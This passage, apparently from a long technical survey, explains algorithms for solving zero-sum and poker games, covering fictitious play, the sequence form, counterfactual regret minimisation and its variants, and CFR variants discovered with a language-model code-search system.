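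Wang also refuted the fixed-rule version, with a game of ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and both players use the tenth once, at the start, to set the scores. While the players cycle within one copy, the scores in the next copy rise until play moves there. The copies are coupled so that play in each one undoes progress made in the others. The highest score grows as $k^2$ over about $k^3$ rounds, compared with $k$ over about $k^2$ rounds in plain rock-paper-scissors, so the error in Wang's game falls only as $t^{-1/3}$.

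Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the rate can be slower still. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they constructed a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the error falls as $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after a prescribed first move. With 76 actions per player ($k = 8$), halving the error takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at Karlin's rate. They developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof system.

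This settles the question for fixed tie-breaking rules, under which no single power of $t$ bounds the convergence rate for all zero-sum games. Two smaller questions remain open. One is whether fictitious play on a game with $n$ actions can be nearly as slow as Robinson's bound allows without relying on ties, since the 2026 games reach only about $t^{-1/\sqrt{n}}$. The other is which properties of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. Nobody found these slow games among ordinary ones, so they are poor evidence of how fictitious play behaves on a typical matrix.

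### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may not converge. Shapley published the standard example in 1964, a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which the loser loses nothing. With the actions relabelled, each player names a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 scores a point if the numbers match. Player 2 scores a point if their number is one ahead of Player 1's, counting 1 as one ahead of 3. Otherwise neither scores. In the only equilibrium, both choose uniformly at random and each earns an average of 1/3 of a point per round.

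Suppose both players start with 1 and keep their current number when scores tie. Player 2 moves ahead to 2, player 1 eventually follows, player 2 moves to 3, and they continue around the circle. The runs between changes last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and so on rounds, and each is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the last. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so the runs soon become negligible compared with the history. Here the newest run always makes up about a third of the history, so it keeps moving the averages around the circle. Both players do fairly well, because one of them scores in every round.

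Researchers have since proved convergence for several other classes of game, including those in which all players receive the same payoff. But Shapley's example rules out a general guarantee, and *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents the example as an early sign that equilibria are easier to compute in zero-sum games than in others.

### The linear program for a matrix game

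A linear program maximises a linear function of some variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Finding player 1's equilibrium strategy has exactly this form. The variables are the probabilities $x_i$ of the rows and a number $v$, the payoff that player 1 can guarantee:

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every column } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0.$$

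One inequality per column is enough, because player 2 cannot do better by mixing columns than by playing the best of them. In rock-paper-scissors the inequalities are

$$x_P - x_S \ge v, \qquad x_S - x_R \ge v, \qquad x_R - x_P \ge v.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $0 \ge 3v$, so player 1 can guarantee at most 0, and only by making all three probabilities equal. Fictitious play approaches this solution as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

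Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. The dual of player 1's program is player 2's, in which player 2 chooses column probabilities to minimise the most that player 1 can win. The two optimal values are equal by a basic theorem of linear programming, and this gives another proof of the minimax theorem. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) traces this connection to von Neumann and Dantzig in the late 1940s. Dantzig's simplex method solves both programs at once.

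The problem is the size of the matrix. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, calculated how it grows in Kuhn poker with $n$ cards. Player 2 has two decisions for each card, one after a pass and one after a bet, which gives $4^n$ pure strategies. That is 64 with three cards and more than a million with ten. The game tree grows far more slowly. It has nine nodes for each of the $n(n-1)$ deals, or about 800 nodes with ten cards.

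Even Leduc poker has too many pure strategies to list. It has 288 information sets if one ignores suits, which do not affect who wins, and Bowling, Burch and colleagues put the number of pure strategies at over $10^{86}$ in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017).

### From complete plans to sequences

Behaviour strategies are compact enough, but they cannot serve as the variables of a linear program because the expected payoff is not linear in them. If player 1 passes with the queen and then calls a bet, the probability of that path includes the product of two variables, player 1's probability of passing and probability of calling.

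The sequence form avoids this by making the product itself the variable. A sequence lists one player's actions on the way to some point in the tree and the information sets where the player took them. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has four sequences for each card: bet; pass; pass and then call; and pass and then fold. With three cards and the empty sequence at the start of the game, this makes 13. Player 2 also has 13, since each card allows two replies to a pass and two to a bet. For a deck of $n$ cards, each player has $4n+1$ sequences, compared with $4^n$ pure strategies.

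A realisation plan $x$ gives each sequence a weight, which is the product of the player's probabilities for the actions in it. With perfect recall, only one of the player's sequences leads to any given information set $I$. Call it $s_I$, and write $s_I a$ for the same sequence followed by action $a$. A set of weights represents a strategy exactly when

$$x(\varnothing) = 1, \qquad \sum_{a \in A(I)} x(s_I a) = x(s_I) \;\text{ for every } I, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

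The weights of the actions at an information set must add up to the weight of the sequence leading there. For the queen in Kuhn poker, the weights of betting and passing add up to 1, and the weights of "pass, call" and "pass, fold" add up to the weight of passing. Dividing $x(s_I a)$ by $x(s_I)$ recovers the behaviour probability, as in the proof of Kuhn's theorem.

The probability of reaching a leaf is now the product of one weight from each player and the probability of the chance moves. Let $M$ be the matrix whose entry for each pair of sequences is the sum of the payoffs at the leaves they lead to, each multiplied by its chance probability. If player 2's plan is $y$, the expected payoff is $x^{\top} M y$, the same form as in a matrix game. In Kuhn poker, $M$ is 13 by 13, and at most 30 of its entries are nonzero, one for each ending of the game.

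To find player 1's best plan, hold $x$ fixed for a moment and consider player 2's best response. It solves a linear program, and by duality we can replace it with one whose variables are values $q_I$, one for each of player 2's information sets, plus a value $q_0$ for the whole game. Each $q_I$ is the payoff player 1 still gets from that point if player 2 responds optimally, weighted by chance and by $x$. Now let $x$ vary again, and the program becomes

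$$\max_{x,\,q}\; q_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_I \;\le\; (M^{\top}x)_{s_I a} + \sum_{I' :\, s_{I'} = s_I a} q_{I'} \;\text{ for every } I \text{ and } a,$$

together with the constraints on $x$ and a similar inequality that limits $q_0$ to the sum of the values at player 2's first information sets, plus any payoffs from hands in which player 2 never acts. The right-hand side adds up what player 1 receives if player 2 takes action $a$: payoffs from hands that end before player 2 moves again, and values from those that continue.

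Take player 2 holding the queen in Kuhn poker after an opening bet. Let $x_J$ and $x_K$ be player 1's weights for betting the jack and the king. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the two inequalities are

$$q \le \tfrac16(2x_K - 2x_J) \;\text{ (call)}, \qquad q \le \tfrac16(x_K + x_J) \;\text{ (fold)}.$$

The right-hand sides are equal when $x_K = 3x_J$, which is the ratio of value bets to bluffs in Kuhn's solution. The full program has 20 variables.

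Several people found this representation independently. Romanovsky (1962) published it first, in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, a three-page paper in a Soviet journal. Von Stengel also credits Reinhard Selten (1988), Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992), and his own work (1996). Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel worked together in 1994 to turn it into a practical algorithm. The linear program grows in proportion to the game tree, and standard methods solve linear programs in polynomial time, so two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall are tractable in theory.

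Sequences also provide the right way to run fictitious play on a tree. A best response can be computed in one pass through the tree, without the matrix, but the players have to average realisation weights, not behaviour probabilities. Suppose one strategy always bets the queen, with an unused instruction to fold after passing, and another always passes and calls. The average of the two passes half the time and, having passed, always calls. Averaging the behaviour probabilities would wrongly make it call only half the time after passing. Rudolph and colleagues describe an equivalent method, in which a player draws one of the past strategies at the start of each game and follows it to the end. Programs that learn the best response and the average with neural networks build on the same idea.

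### Hardness without perfect recall

The constraints on a realisation plan depend on perfect recall. If a player forgets earlier actions, several sequences can lead to the same information set, and the player must use the same probabilities after all of them. Linear constraints cannot express this in general.

No other method is likely to solve games with imperfect recall efficiently in general. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff, even in a two-player zero-sum game. An efficient method would therefore also solve many other problems that researchers believe cannot be solved efficiently.

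A one-player game shows why imperfect recall makes games hard to solve. Chance picks a clause, such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$", from a logical formula. The player then gives a truth value for each variable in the clause in turn, without remembering the clause or any earlier answers, and wins if the answers make the clause true. Since each variable has a single information set, a pure strategy is an assignment of truth values to all the variables in the formula. The player can win for certain only if some assignment makes every clause true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. With perfect recall, the player could tailor the answers to each clause.

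### Gala

Koller and Pfeffer used the sequence form in a system called Gala. A user describes the rules of a game in a short program, including what each player sees, and Gala builds the game tree with its information sets, generates the linear program and solves it. One of their examples is blind tic-tac-toe, in which players may write either an X or an O each turn, and the opponent learns which square they marked but not which symbol they wrote.

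They compared Gala with the normal-form method on Kuhn poker with larger decks and on a game about arms-control inspections. The normal-form method became unusable on trees that the sequence form handled easily. On poker trees of up to roughly 25,000 nodes, solving the linear program took less than ten seconds, and generating it took most of the total time. Inspection games took longer. Koller and Pfeffer (1997) reported in *Representations and Solutions for Game-Theoretic Problems* that the sequence form's exponential advantage held in practice as well as in theory. By then the system had solved poker games with up to 140,000 nodes.

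The solutions resembled ordinary poker play. With eight cards, the first player often bets the lowest card, bets the second-lowest somewhat less often, never bets the middle cards, and bets the high ones. But the program optimises only the value of the whole game, so its strategy can be poor after a mistake that a perfect opponent would never make. A player who can guarantee a win of one dollar might not exploit a blunder that would let them win thousands, because winning one dollar is still consistent with equilibrium.

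Texas hold'em remained far beyond Gala. Koller and Pfeffer wrote that they were "nowhere close" to solving poker at its real size, and doubted they ever would. Published counts vary, but Bowling and colleagues give two-player limit hold'em $3.16 \times 10^{17}$ states, about two trillion times as many as Gala's largest poker trees had. They count $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets, and treating equivalent suits alike reduces the number to $1.38 \times 10^{13}$. Efficient linear-programming methods need memory proportional to the square of that number, or around $10^{26}$ entries.

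Chess programs handle an enormous tree by searching only the part below the current position. Koller and Pfeffer saw that this fails in poker, because the player does not know which node the game has reached, and the opponent's information sets may include nodes outside the part being searched. Since the optimal strategy in small poker games often treats similar hands alike, they suggested that a program could group the deals into clusters and solve the resulting smaller game completely. Researchers later used this approach to build linear programs for simplified hold'em.

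## Counterfactual regret minimisation and its faster variants, 2007 to 2026

By the mid-2000s, linear programs could solve simplified versions of hold'em with around $10^7$ states, and newer iterative methods had reached $10^{10}$. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* and used it on a simplified version with $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states. Many of the best-known poker programs since then have used some form of CFR.

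As in fictitious play, two imaginary players play the game over and over, and the answer is the average of their strategies. But a CFR player keeps a separate score for every action at every information set and adjusts each decision on its own, instead of computing a best response to the opponent's history. The central theorem of CFR is that these separate adjustments together produce good play in the whole game.

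### Regret matching at one decision

Suppose a player faces the same decision in every round, but the payoffs of the actions keep changing. In round $t$ the player picks probabilities $\sigma^t(a)$ and then learns $v^t(a)$, what each action would have earned. The regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds is

$$R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v^t(a) - \sum_b \sigma^t(b)\,v^t(b)\Big).$$

Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

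$$\sigma^{T+1}(a) = \frac{R^T(a)^+}{\sum_b R^T(b)^+}, \qquad x^+ = \max(x, 0).$$

If no regret is positive, any strategy will do, and programs usually choose uniformly at random.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the player starts with equal probabilities and the opponent plays paper. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are −1, 0 and 1, so the player next chooses scissors for certain. If the opponent then plays rock, the total regrets become 0, 2 and 1, and the player next chooses paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3. Fictitious play would choose paper for certain, because paper has the highest total regret.

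The rule goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell, who used it in 1956 in a proof about pursuing several objectives at once. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell made it known as a way of playing games in 2000. As Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, a thesis on solving games with hidden information, explains, it guarantees

$$R^T(a) \le L\sqrt{|A|\,T} \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $L$ is the largest difference between two actions' payoffs in any round.

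The proof uses the fact that the strategy plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret so far. An action's new regret in a round is its payoff minus the strategy's expected payoff, so the new regrets average to zero when weighted by the strategy's probabilities. The vector of new regrets is therefore orthogonal to the vector of positive regrets. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the positive regret vector grows by at most $|A|L^2$ per round, so after $T$ rounds its length is at most $L\sqrt{|A|T}$.

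Average regret therefore falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary who knows the rule picks the payoffs. Fictitious play lacks this guarantee. No algorithm can achieve a faster rate against every adversary, but the faster methods below exploit the fact that two players who both follow known rules are not adversaries in this sense.

### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Now let two players repeat a zero-sum game, with regret measured over complete strategies. Add up their regrets. The payoffs they actually received cancel, and what remains is the most each could have earned against the other's average strategy $\bar\sigma$:

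$$R_1^T + R_2^T = T\Big(\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \bar\sigma_2) + \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2')\Big) = T \cdot \mathrm{NashConv}(\bar\sigma).$$

Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) point out in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* that this is an exact equality. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. The equation does not constrain the players' current strategies, which may cycle forever.

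Regret matching could in principle run directly on a poker game by treating each pure strategy as an action, but even Leduc poker has far too many pure strategies to store a regret for each.

### Counterfactual value and regret

CFR avoids this by running regret matching separately at each information set. Regret matching needs a payoff for each action, and CFR works because of how it chooses that payoff.

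Let $\pi_i(h)$ be the product of player $i$'s own action probabilities on the way to history $h$, and $\pi_{-i}(h)$ the product of everyone else's, chance included. Write $u_i(ha)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff once action $a$ follows $h$ and all players then keep to their current strategies. The counterfactual value of $a$ at information set $I$ is

$$v_i(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u_i(ha).$$

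The value of the whole information set, $v_i(I)$, is the average of these over the current strategy. The regret added at iteration $t$ is

$$r^t(I,a) = v_i^t(I,a) - v_i^t(I),$$

and $R^T(I,a)$ is its sum over $T$ iterations. The weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting to $I$, as if the player had tried to get there. A player who currently never passes can therefore still learn how to play after a pass.

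Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the player's regret in the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive local regrets:

$$R_i^T \le \sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}_i} \max_a R^T(I,a)^+.$$

To see why, compare the strategies $\sigma^t$ that the player used with some fixed alternative $\sigma^*$. Change $\sigma^t$ into $\sigma^*$ one information set at a time, starting with the earliest decisions. When the change reaches $I$, the player already follows $\sigma^*$ on the way there and still follows $\sigma^t$ afterwards. The payoff therefore changes by the probability that $\sigma^*$ plays to reach $I$, multiplied by the local gain from switching. Adding up all the changes gives

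$$\sum_t \big(u_i(\sigma^*, \sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t)\big) = \sum_{I} \pi_i^{\sigma^*}(I) \sum_a \sigma^*(a \mid I)\, R^T(I,a).$$

The factor $\pi_i^{\sigma^*}(I)$ is at most 1, and the inner sum is at most the largest positive regret at $I$, which gives the theorem.

The argument needs perfect recall, which guarantees that the player's own actions contribute the same probability to reaching every history in $I$. Without perfect recall, the bound can fail, according to *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012).

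Combining the theorem with the regret-matching bound gives

$$R_i^T \le \Delta_i\, |\mathcal{I}_i| \sqrt{A_i\, T},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the range of the player's payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ the number of information sets and $A_i$ the largest number of actions at any of them. For Kuhn poker these are 4, 6 and 2. NashConv is then at most $68/\sqrt{T}$, and guaranteeing a value of 0.01 takes 46 million iterations.

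Such bounds are very loose. Burch tightened the one for limit hold'em by a factor of at least 26,000, mainly by accounting for how rarely chance deals the cards that lead to any given information set. Even so, the new bound for the first player falls below the maximum possible regret, 48 big blinds a hand, only after 7,767 iterations. A faster variant of CFR produced Cepheus, the program that essentially solved the game, in 1,579 iterations.

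### The first iterations in Kuhn poker

At the start every regret is zero, so both players choose uniformly at random everywhere. Player 1's expected payoffs at the opening decision are:

| Card | Bet | Pass | Advantage of betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| Queen | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| King | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the king, for example, a bet wins one chip if player 2 folds and two if player 2 calls, for an average of 1.5.

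The current strategy bets half the time, so with every card, betting earns 0.375 more than the strategy and passing earns 0.375 less. Chance deals each card with probability 1/3 and nobody else has acted yet, so each regret is multiplied by 1/3. This gives weighted regrets of +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for passing. Only betting has positive regret, so player 1 always bets in the second iteration.

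Always betting is a poor strategy because Player 2 can fold the jack and call with the queen or king, winning an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand. This makes it exactly as exploitable as the nit in the first seat, which never bets without the king.

Player 2 has also updated, and now calls with the queen and king, folds the jack, and bets after every pass. Against this, player 1 would do better to pass with any card: by 1 chip with the jack and by 0.5 with the queen or king. Dividing by three and adding to the earlier regrets gives:

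| Card | Regret for betting | Regret for passing | Next probability of betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0.125 | 0.208 | 3/8 |
| Queen | 0.125 | 0.042 | 3/4 |
| King | 0.125 | 0.042 | 3/4 |

Player 1 already bluffs less often than they bet the king. They still make the mistake of betting the queen, which takes more iterations to disappear.

Over the first two iterations, player 1's average strategy bets three quarters of the time with each card. For later decisions the average needs weights, as in fictitious play on a tree:

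$$\bar\sigma_i^T(a \mid I) = \frac{\sum_t \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\, \sigma^t(a \mid I)}{\sum_t \pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

In the second iteration player 1 never passes, so that iteration gets no weight in player 1's average reply to a bet after passing. The average reply is still to call or fold with equal probability. The regrets at that information set have changed, though, because they don't depend on whether player 1 chose to pass.

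### What an iteration costs

A complete iteration of CFR turns regrets into strategies, passes through the tree to compute counterfactual values, and updates the regrets and the average strategy. Its main advantage over linear programming is that it uses less memory, because it permanently stores only two numbers for each action at each information set.

Counterfactual regret minimisation can use rules other than regret matching. According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), any efficient regret-minimising rule at the information sets gives an error proportional to the total number of sequences divided by $\sqrt{T}$. One alternative, Hedge, weights actions exponentially by their past payoffs. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions, which is better than regret matching's square root of the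 number itself. But regret matching has no parameters to tune, whereas Hedge has a step size that needs tuning, possibly at every information set.

CFR also suits parallel hardware. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, rewrote it as a series of matrix operations, one for each level of the game tree, so that a graphics processor can handle a whole level at once. In tests on seven games, their program was up to 18,889 times faster than OpenSpiel's Python version of CFR on an ordinary processor and up to 3,413 times faster than its C++ version. This shortens solving time but does not necessarily allow larger games to fit in memory.

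### Sampling the tree

In their poker experiments, Zinkevich and colleagues drew one deal at random at each iteration and updated only the information sets it could reach. Each iteration therefore visited 18,496 states out of 1.65 trillion. After 200 million iterations, which took less than two days, the strategy's exploitability within the simplified game was under 13 mbb/hand, although the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. After two billion iterations, exploitability had fallen to 2.2 mbb/hand.

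In 2009 Marc Lanctot, Kevin Waugh, Zinkevich and Michael Bowling generalised this idea as Monte Carlo CFR. Each iteration samples some of the game's endings and estimates counterfactual values from those alone. To keep the estimates right on average, it divides each ending's contribution by $q(z)$, the probability of sampling that ending:

$$\tilde v_i(I,a) = \sum_{\text{sampled } z} \frac{\pi_{-i}(h)\, \pi(ha, z)\, u_i(z)}{q(z)}.$$

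The sum covers sampled endings $z$ that pass through $I$ and $a$. Here $h$ is the history in $I$ on the way to $z$, and $\pi(ha,z)$ is the probability of continuing from $ha$ to $z$.

External sampling draws chance events and the opponent's actions at random, but tries every action of the player whose regrets it is updating. The sampling probability then exactly cancels the opponent's and chance's probabilities, so no large weights appear. Outcome sampling draws a single complete play, so each iteration takes very little computation. But when it samples from the current strategies, it has to divide by the player's own probability of reaching $I$ and choosing $a$.

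In the first iteration on Kuhn poker, the true counterfactual value of betting the king is 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5. External sampling estimates it as 2 if the opponent calls, 1 if the opponent folds and 0 if player 1 has another card. Outcome sampling estimates it as 4 if the opponent calls, 2 if the opponent folds and 0 on the five plays in six where player 1 does not bet a king. Both methods give 0.5 on average, but the variance is 0.58 for external sampling and 1.42 for outcome sampling.

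The gap widens in longer games. Outcome sampling must also mix in some random exploration, because a strategy that always bets would otherwise never sample a pass. If the sampler picks each of a player's ten actions along a path with probability 0.3, the weight at the last decision is $1/0.3^{10}$, or about 170,000. Burch's general bound for Monte Carlo CFR likewise grows in inverse proportion to the smallest probability of sampling any ending. External sampling gives steadier estimates, but it must follow all of one player's actions, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

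### First-order methods

CFR's guaranteed error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but methods with a guaranteed rate of $1/T$ already existed when CFR appeared. They treat the sequence form as an optimisation problem, $\max_x \min_y x^\top M y$, and move each player's realisation plan in the direction that improves that player's payoff. They are first-order methods, meaning that they use only the gradient, which here is the payoff of each sequence against the opponent's current plan.

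Plain gradient steps tend to make the players' strategies cycle. Arkadi Nemirovski's mirror-prox method (2004) takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to move from the original point. Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique (2005) replaces the best-response payoff, which has sharp corners, with a smooth approximation and gradually removes the smoothing. Andrew Gilpin and colleagues later adapted this technique to the sequence form.

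An iteration of the excessive gap technique takes about as much computation as one of CFR, but the constants in its bound are much larger. Burch calculated worst-case running times for limit hold'em of about $5 \times 10^{25}/\varepsilon^2$ operations for CFR and more than $10^{37}/\varepsilon$ for the excessive gap technique. By these figures, the excessive gap technique overtakes CFR only when the permitted error ε is below about four trillionths of a big blind, despite its better convergence rate. Burch warns that both bounds are loose, especially the second. In practice the choice has also depended on convenience, since the excessive gap technique needs a step size and stores three numbers per sequence instead of CFR's two.

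### CFR+

In 2014 Oskari Tammelin proposed CFR+, which changes CFR in three ways. It replaces regret matching with regret matching+, which resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration:

$$Q^t(I,a) = \max\big(Q^{t-1}(I,a) + r^t(I,a),\; 0\big).$$

It gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ in the average strategy, so poor early strategies count for less. The players also take turns updating, so player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just computed instead of the previous one.

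Burch gives an example of why resetting helps. Action $l$ earns 1 and action $r$ earns −1 for 100 rounds, and then the payoffs swap for another 100. Ordinary regret matching builds up a regret of −199 for $r$ in the first half. It keeps playing $l$ throughout the second half, while that regret rises back towards zero, and finishes with a total payoff of −1. Regret matching+ holds the regret for $r$ at zero during the first half, moves two thirds of its probability to $r$ one round after the swap, and finishes with about 196 out of a possible 200. Such changes in the best action are common in self-play, because the opponent is learning too.

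Burch's bound for CFR+ is twice as large as the one for CFR, but the measured improvement over CFR is large. The table gives Burch's estimates of $k$, where the exploitability of the average strategy falls as $T^{-k}$, fitted to the last 90% of each run. Rhode Island hold'em is a research game with 52 million information sets.

| Game | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Leduc poker | 0.66 | 1.52 |
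| Rhode Island hold'em | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| Random 1000 × 1000 matrix games | 0.74 | 1.69 |
| Leduc poker, both players updating at once | 0.52 | 0.60 |

At these rates, 1,000 iterations of CFR+ in Rhode Island hold'em achieve about as much as 200,000 iterations of CFR. Burch suspected that the advantage is temporary. In a small coin-matching game, every regret was positive after 41 iterations, and the two regret rules were identical from then on. In a large game, though, the temporary phase may be the only one that matters.

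The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on the players updating their strategies in turn. This also explains why CFR+ combines badly with sampling, because if each iteration updates only a small part of the tree, the players are in effect responding to old strategies. Burch's group tried and failed to build a sampled version of CFR+ that beat Monte Carlo CFR.

Nobody has fully explained the benefit of alternation, which is often a factor of ten to a hundred. A common explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like a perfect prediction. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, tested this by comparing two algorithms that both let player 2 calculate regrets against player 1's newest strategy. The alternating version adds these regrets to the stored ones, while the predictive version uses them to choose one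 strategy and then discards them.

On a family of two-action games, the predictive version ended 5 to 154 times as exploitable as the alternating version, with a median of about 29. Its strategy kept jumping between pure actions, while the alternating version's strategy moved in ever smaller steps. Li and Huang then tested three other standard explanations for the speedup on 47 matrix games, two poker games and a dice game. None of the usual algorithms based on those explanations reproduced it.

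### Discounting old regrets

Early mistakes can leave large positive regrets that slow learning even when negative regrets are reset. Suppose three actions always earn 1, 0 and −1,000,000. Regret matching starts by choosing uniformly, which loses about 333,000 on average, so both good actions acquire regrets of about 333,000. The gap between these regrets then grows by only one point per round, and the player needs about 471,000 rounds to reach the point of always choosing the best action. Linear CFR, which multiplies round $t$'s regrets by $t$, cuts this to about 970 rounds.

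Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, shrinks positive and negative regrets at different rates:

$$R^t(I,a) = d_t\, R^{t-1}(I,a) + r^t(I,a), \qquad d_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{t^{\alpha}}{t^{\alpha}+1} & \text{if } R^{t-1}(I,a) \ge 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{t^{\beta}}{t^{\beta}+1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Their recommended setting was $\alpha = 3/2$ and $\beta = 0$, with weights of $t^2$ in the average. Positive regrets then shrink noticeably only in the early iterations, while negative ones halve on every iteration. An action with a large negative regret can therefore return to play quickly, though not as quickly as in CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero immediately.

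### Predicting the next regret

Predictive CFR+, which Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Sandholm introduced in 2021, adds a guess about the next iteration before choosing a strategy:

$$\sigma^{t+1}(a \mid I) \propto \big(Q^t(I,a) + m^{t+1}(I,a)\big)^+.$$

The guess $m^{t+1}$ is usually the latest regret, $r^t$. After the iteration, the player updates $Q$ with the true regret and discards the guess. The regret bound depends on the size of the prediction errors instead of the size of the regrets, so it is small when the opponent's strategy changes slowly.

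Zhang and colleagues describe this as the best method on most benchmarks, although it does worse than other variants on some poker games. It also has no better worst-case rate than CFR. On the matrix game

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

its error falls only as $T^{-1/2}$ when the players update at the same time.

The cause becomes clear if we treat regret matching+ as a gradient method. The strategy is the regret vector scaled to add up to 1, so adding a new regret moves the strategy by roughly that regret divided by the vector's length. A longer vector therefore means smaller steps. In ordinary regret matching the length never shrinks, so the steps get smaller over time. With predictions it can shrink, and the player then makes large jumps that the opponent cannot predict.

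Zhang and colleagues' variant, IREG-PRM+, shifts each prediction so that the regret vector's length never decreases, and takes a trial step as mirror-prox does. They proved that its average strategies converge at the rate $1/T$ in zero-sum matrix games. When it runs inside CFR, the proof requires an equilibrium in which each player's own strategy gives all of that player's information sets a positive chance of being reached. Kuhn poker has such an equilibrium for any α below 1/3. A game has none if, in every equilibrium, some player never takes an action after which that player might have to move again.

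No algorithm was best on all six test games, which included Kuhn and Leduc poker. A version of gradient descent with a similar automatic step size performed about as well as IREG-PRM+. This suggests that CFR's practical success owes much to choosing a good step size at each information set without tuning. For both new methods, the error of the last iterate appeared to shrink by a roughly constant factor per iteration, which is much faster than any of these guarantees and has no theoretical explanation yet.

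### Variants written by a language model

The design choices in these variants (how to discount, whether to predict, how to weight the average) leave a large space to search by hand. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zun Li, John Schultz, Daniel Hennes and Lanctot of Google DeepMind automated this search with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the better-scoring versions. They started from CFR+ and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the code that accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. They scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games.

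The result was VAD-CFR (volatility-adaptive discounted CFR). It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games, including the four used in the search, and ranked in the top three on all 18. The comparison also included CFR+, discounted CFR and several predictive versions.

The program was also complicated. It tracked how much the regrets were fluctuating, adjusted its discounts to match, and increased every new positive regret by 10%. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured the change on the 14 games not used in the search, averaging over the middle half of the results:

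| Part removed | Exploitability on unseen games |
|---|---|
| Leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average | about 100 times higher |
| Different discounts for positive and negative regrets | about 12 times higher |
| Prediction | about 8 times higher |
| The 10% increase | 1.6 times higher |
| Tracking fluctuations | 7% higher |

WOP-CFR (warm-started optimistic predictive CFR) combines the three parts of VAD-CFR that mattered most. Its exploitability was about six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the four training games but 24% lower on the unseen ones. Much of the rest of VAD-CFR had therefore been fitted to the training games. WOP-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games.

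WOP-CFR uses the discount for positive regrets and the averaging weights that Brown and Sandholm recommended. For negative regrets it sets $\beta = -0.1$, so by the thousandth iteration it keeps a third of the old value at each update, instead of the half kept under their setting. To choose a strategy, it adds the latest regret, multiplied by $1/(1 + t/100)$, to the discounted total and raises the positive part of the sum to the power 1.5. This favours the leading action more strongly than regret matching does.

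The 500-iteration delay is harder to judge. Omitting the first 500 iterations from the average made the largest difference, even though weights of $t^2$ would have given them only an eighth of the total weight. But 500 is exactly half the length of the runs on which AlphaEvolve scored its programs, so the best delay for a longer run may be different. WOP-CFR has no convergence proof, comes from a single AlphaEvolve run, and was tested only on games with fewer than 350,000 information sets.

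## Abstraction and the solving of limit hold'em, 1998 to 2015

An abstraction is a smaller game, made by merging a player's information sets or removing actions, that a program solves in place of the full one. For more than a decade, almost every strong poker program played a strategy computed this way. Researchers assumed that a more detailed abstraction would bring the strategy closer to equilibrium, but they couldn't check this in any form of hold'em that people play until 2011. The first exact measurements that year showed that the leading programs were still far from equilibrium. By 2015, computers could solve limit hold'em while merging only hands that are identical except for the names of the suits.

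### Merging hands that differ only in suit

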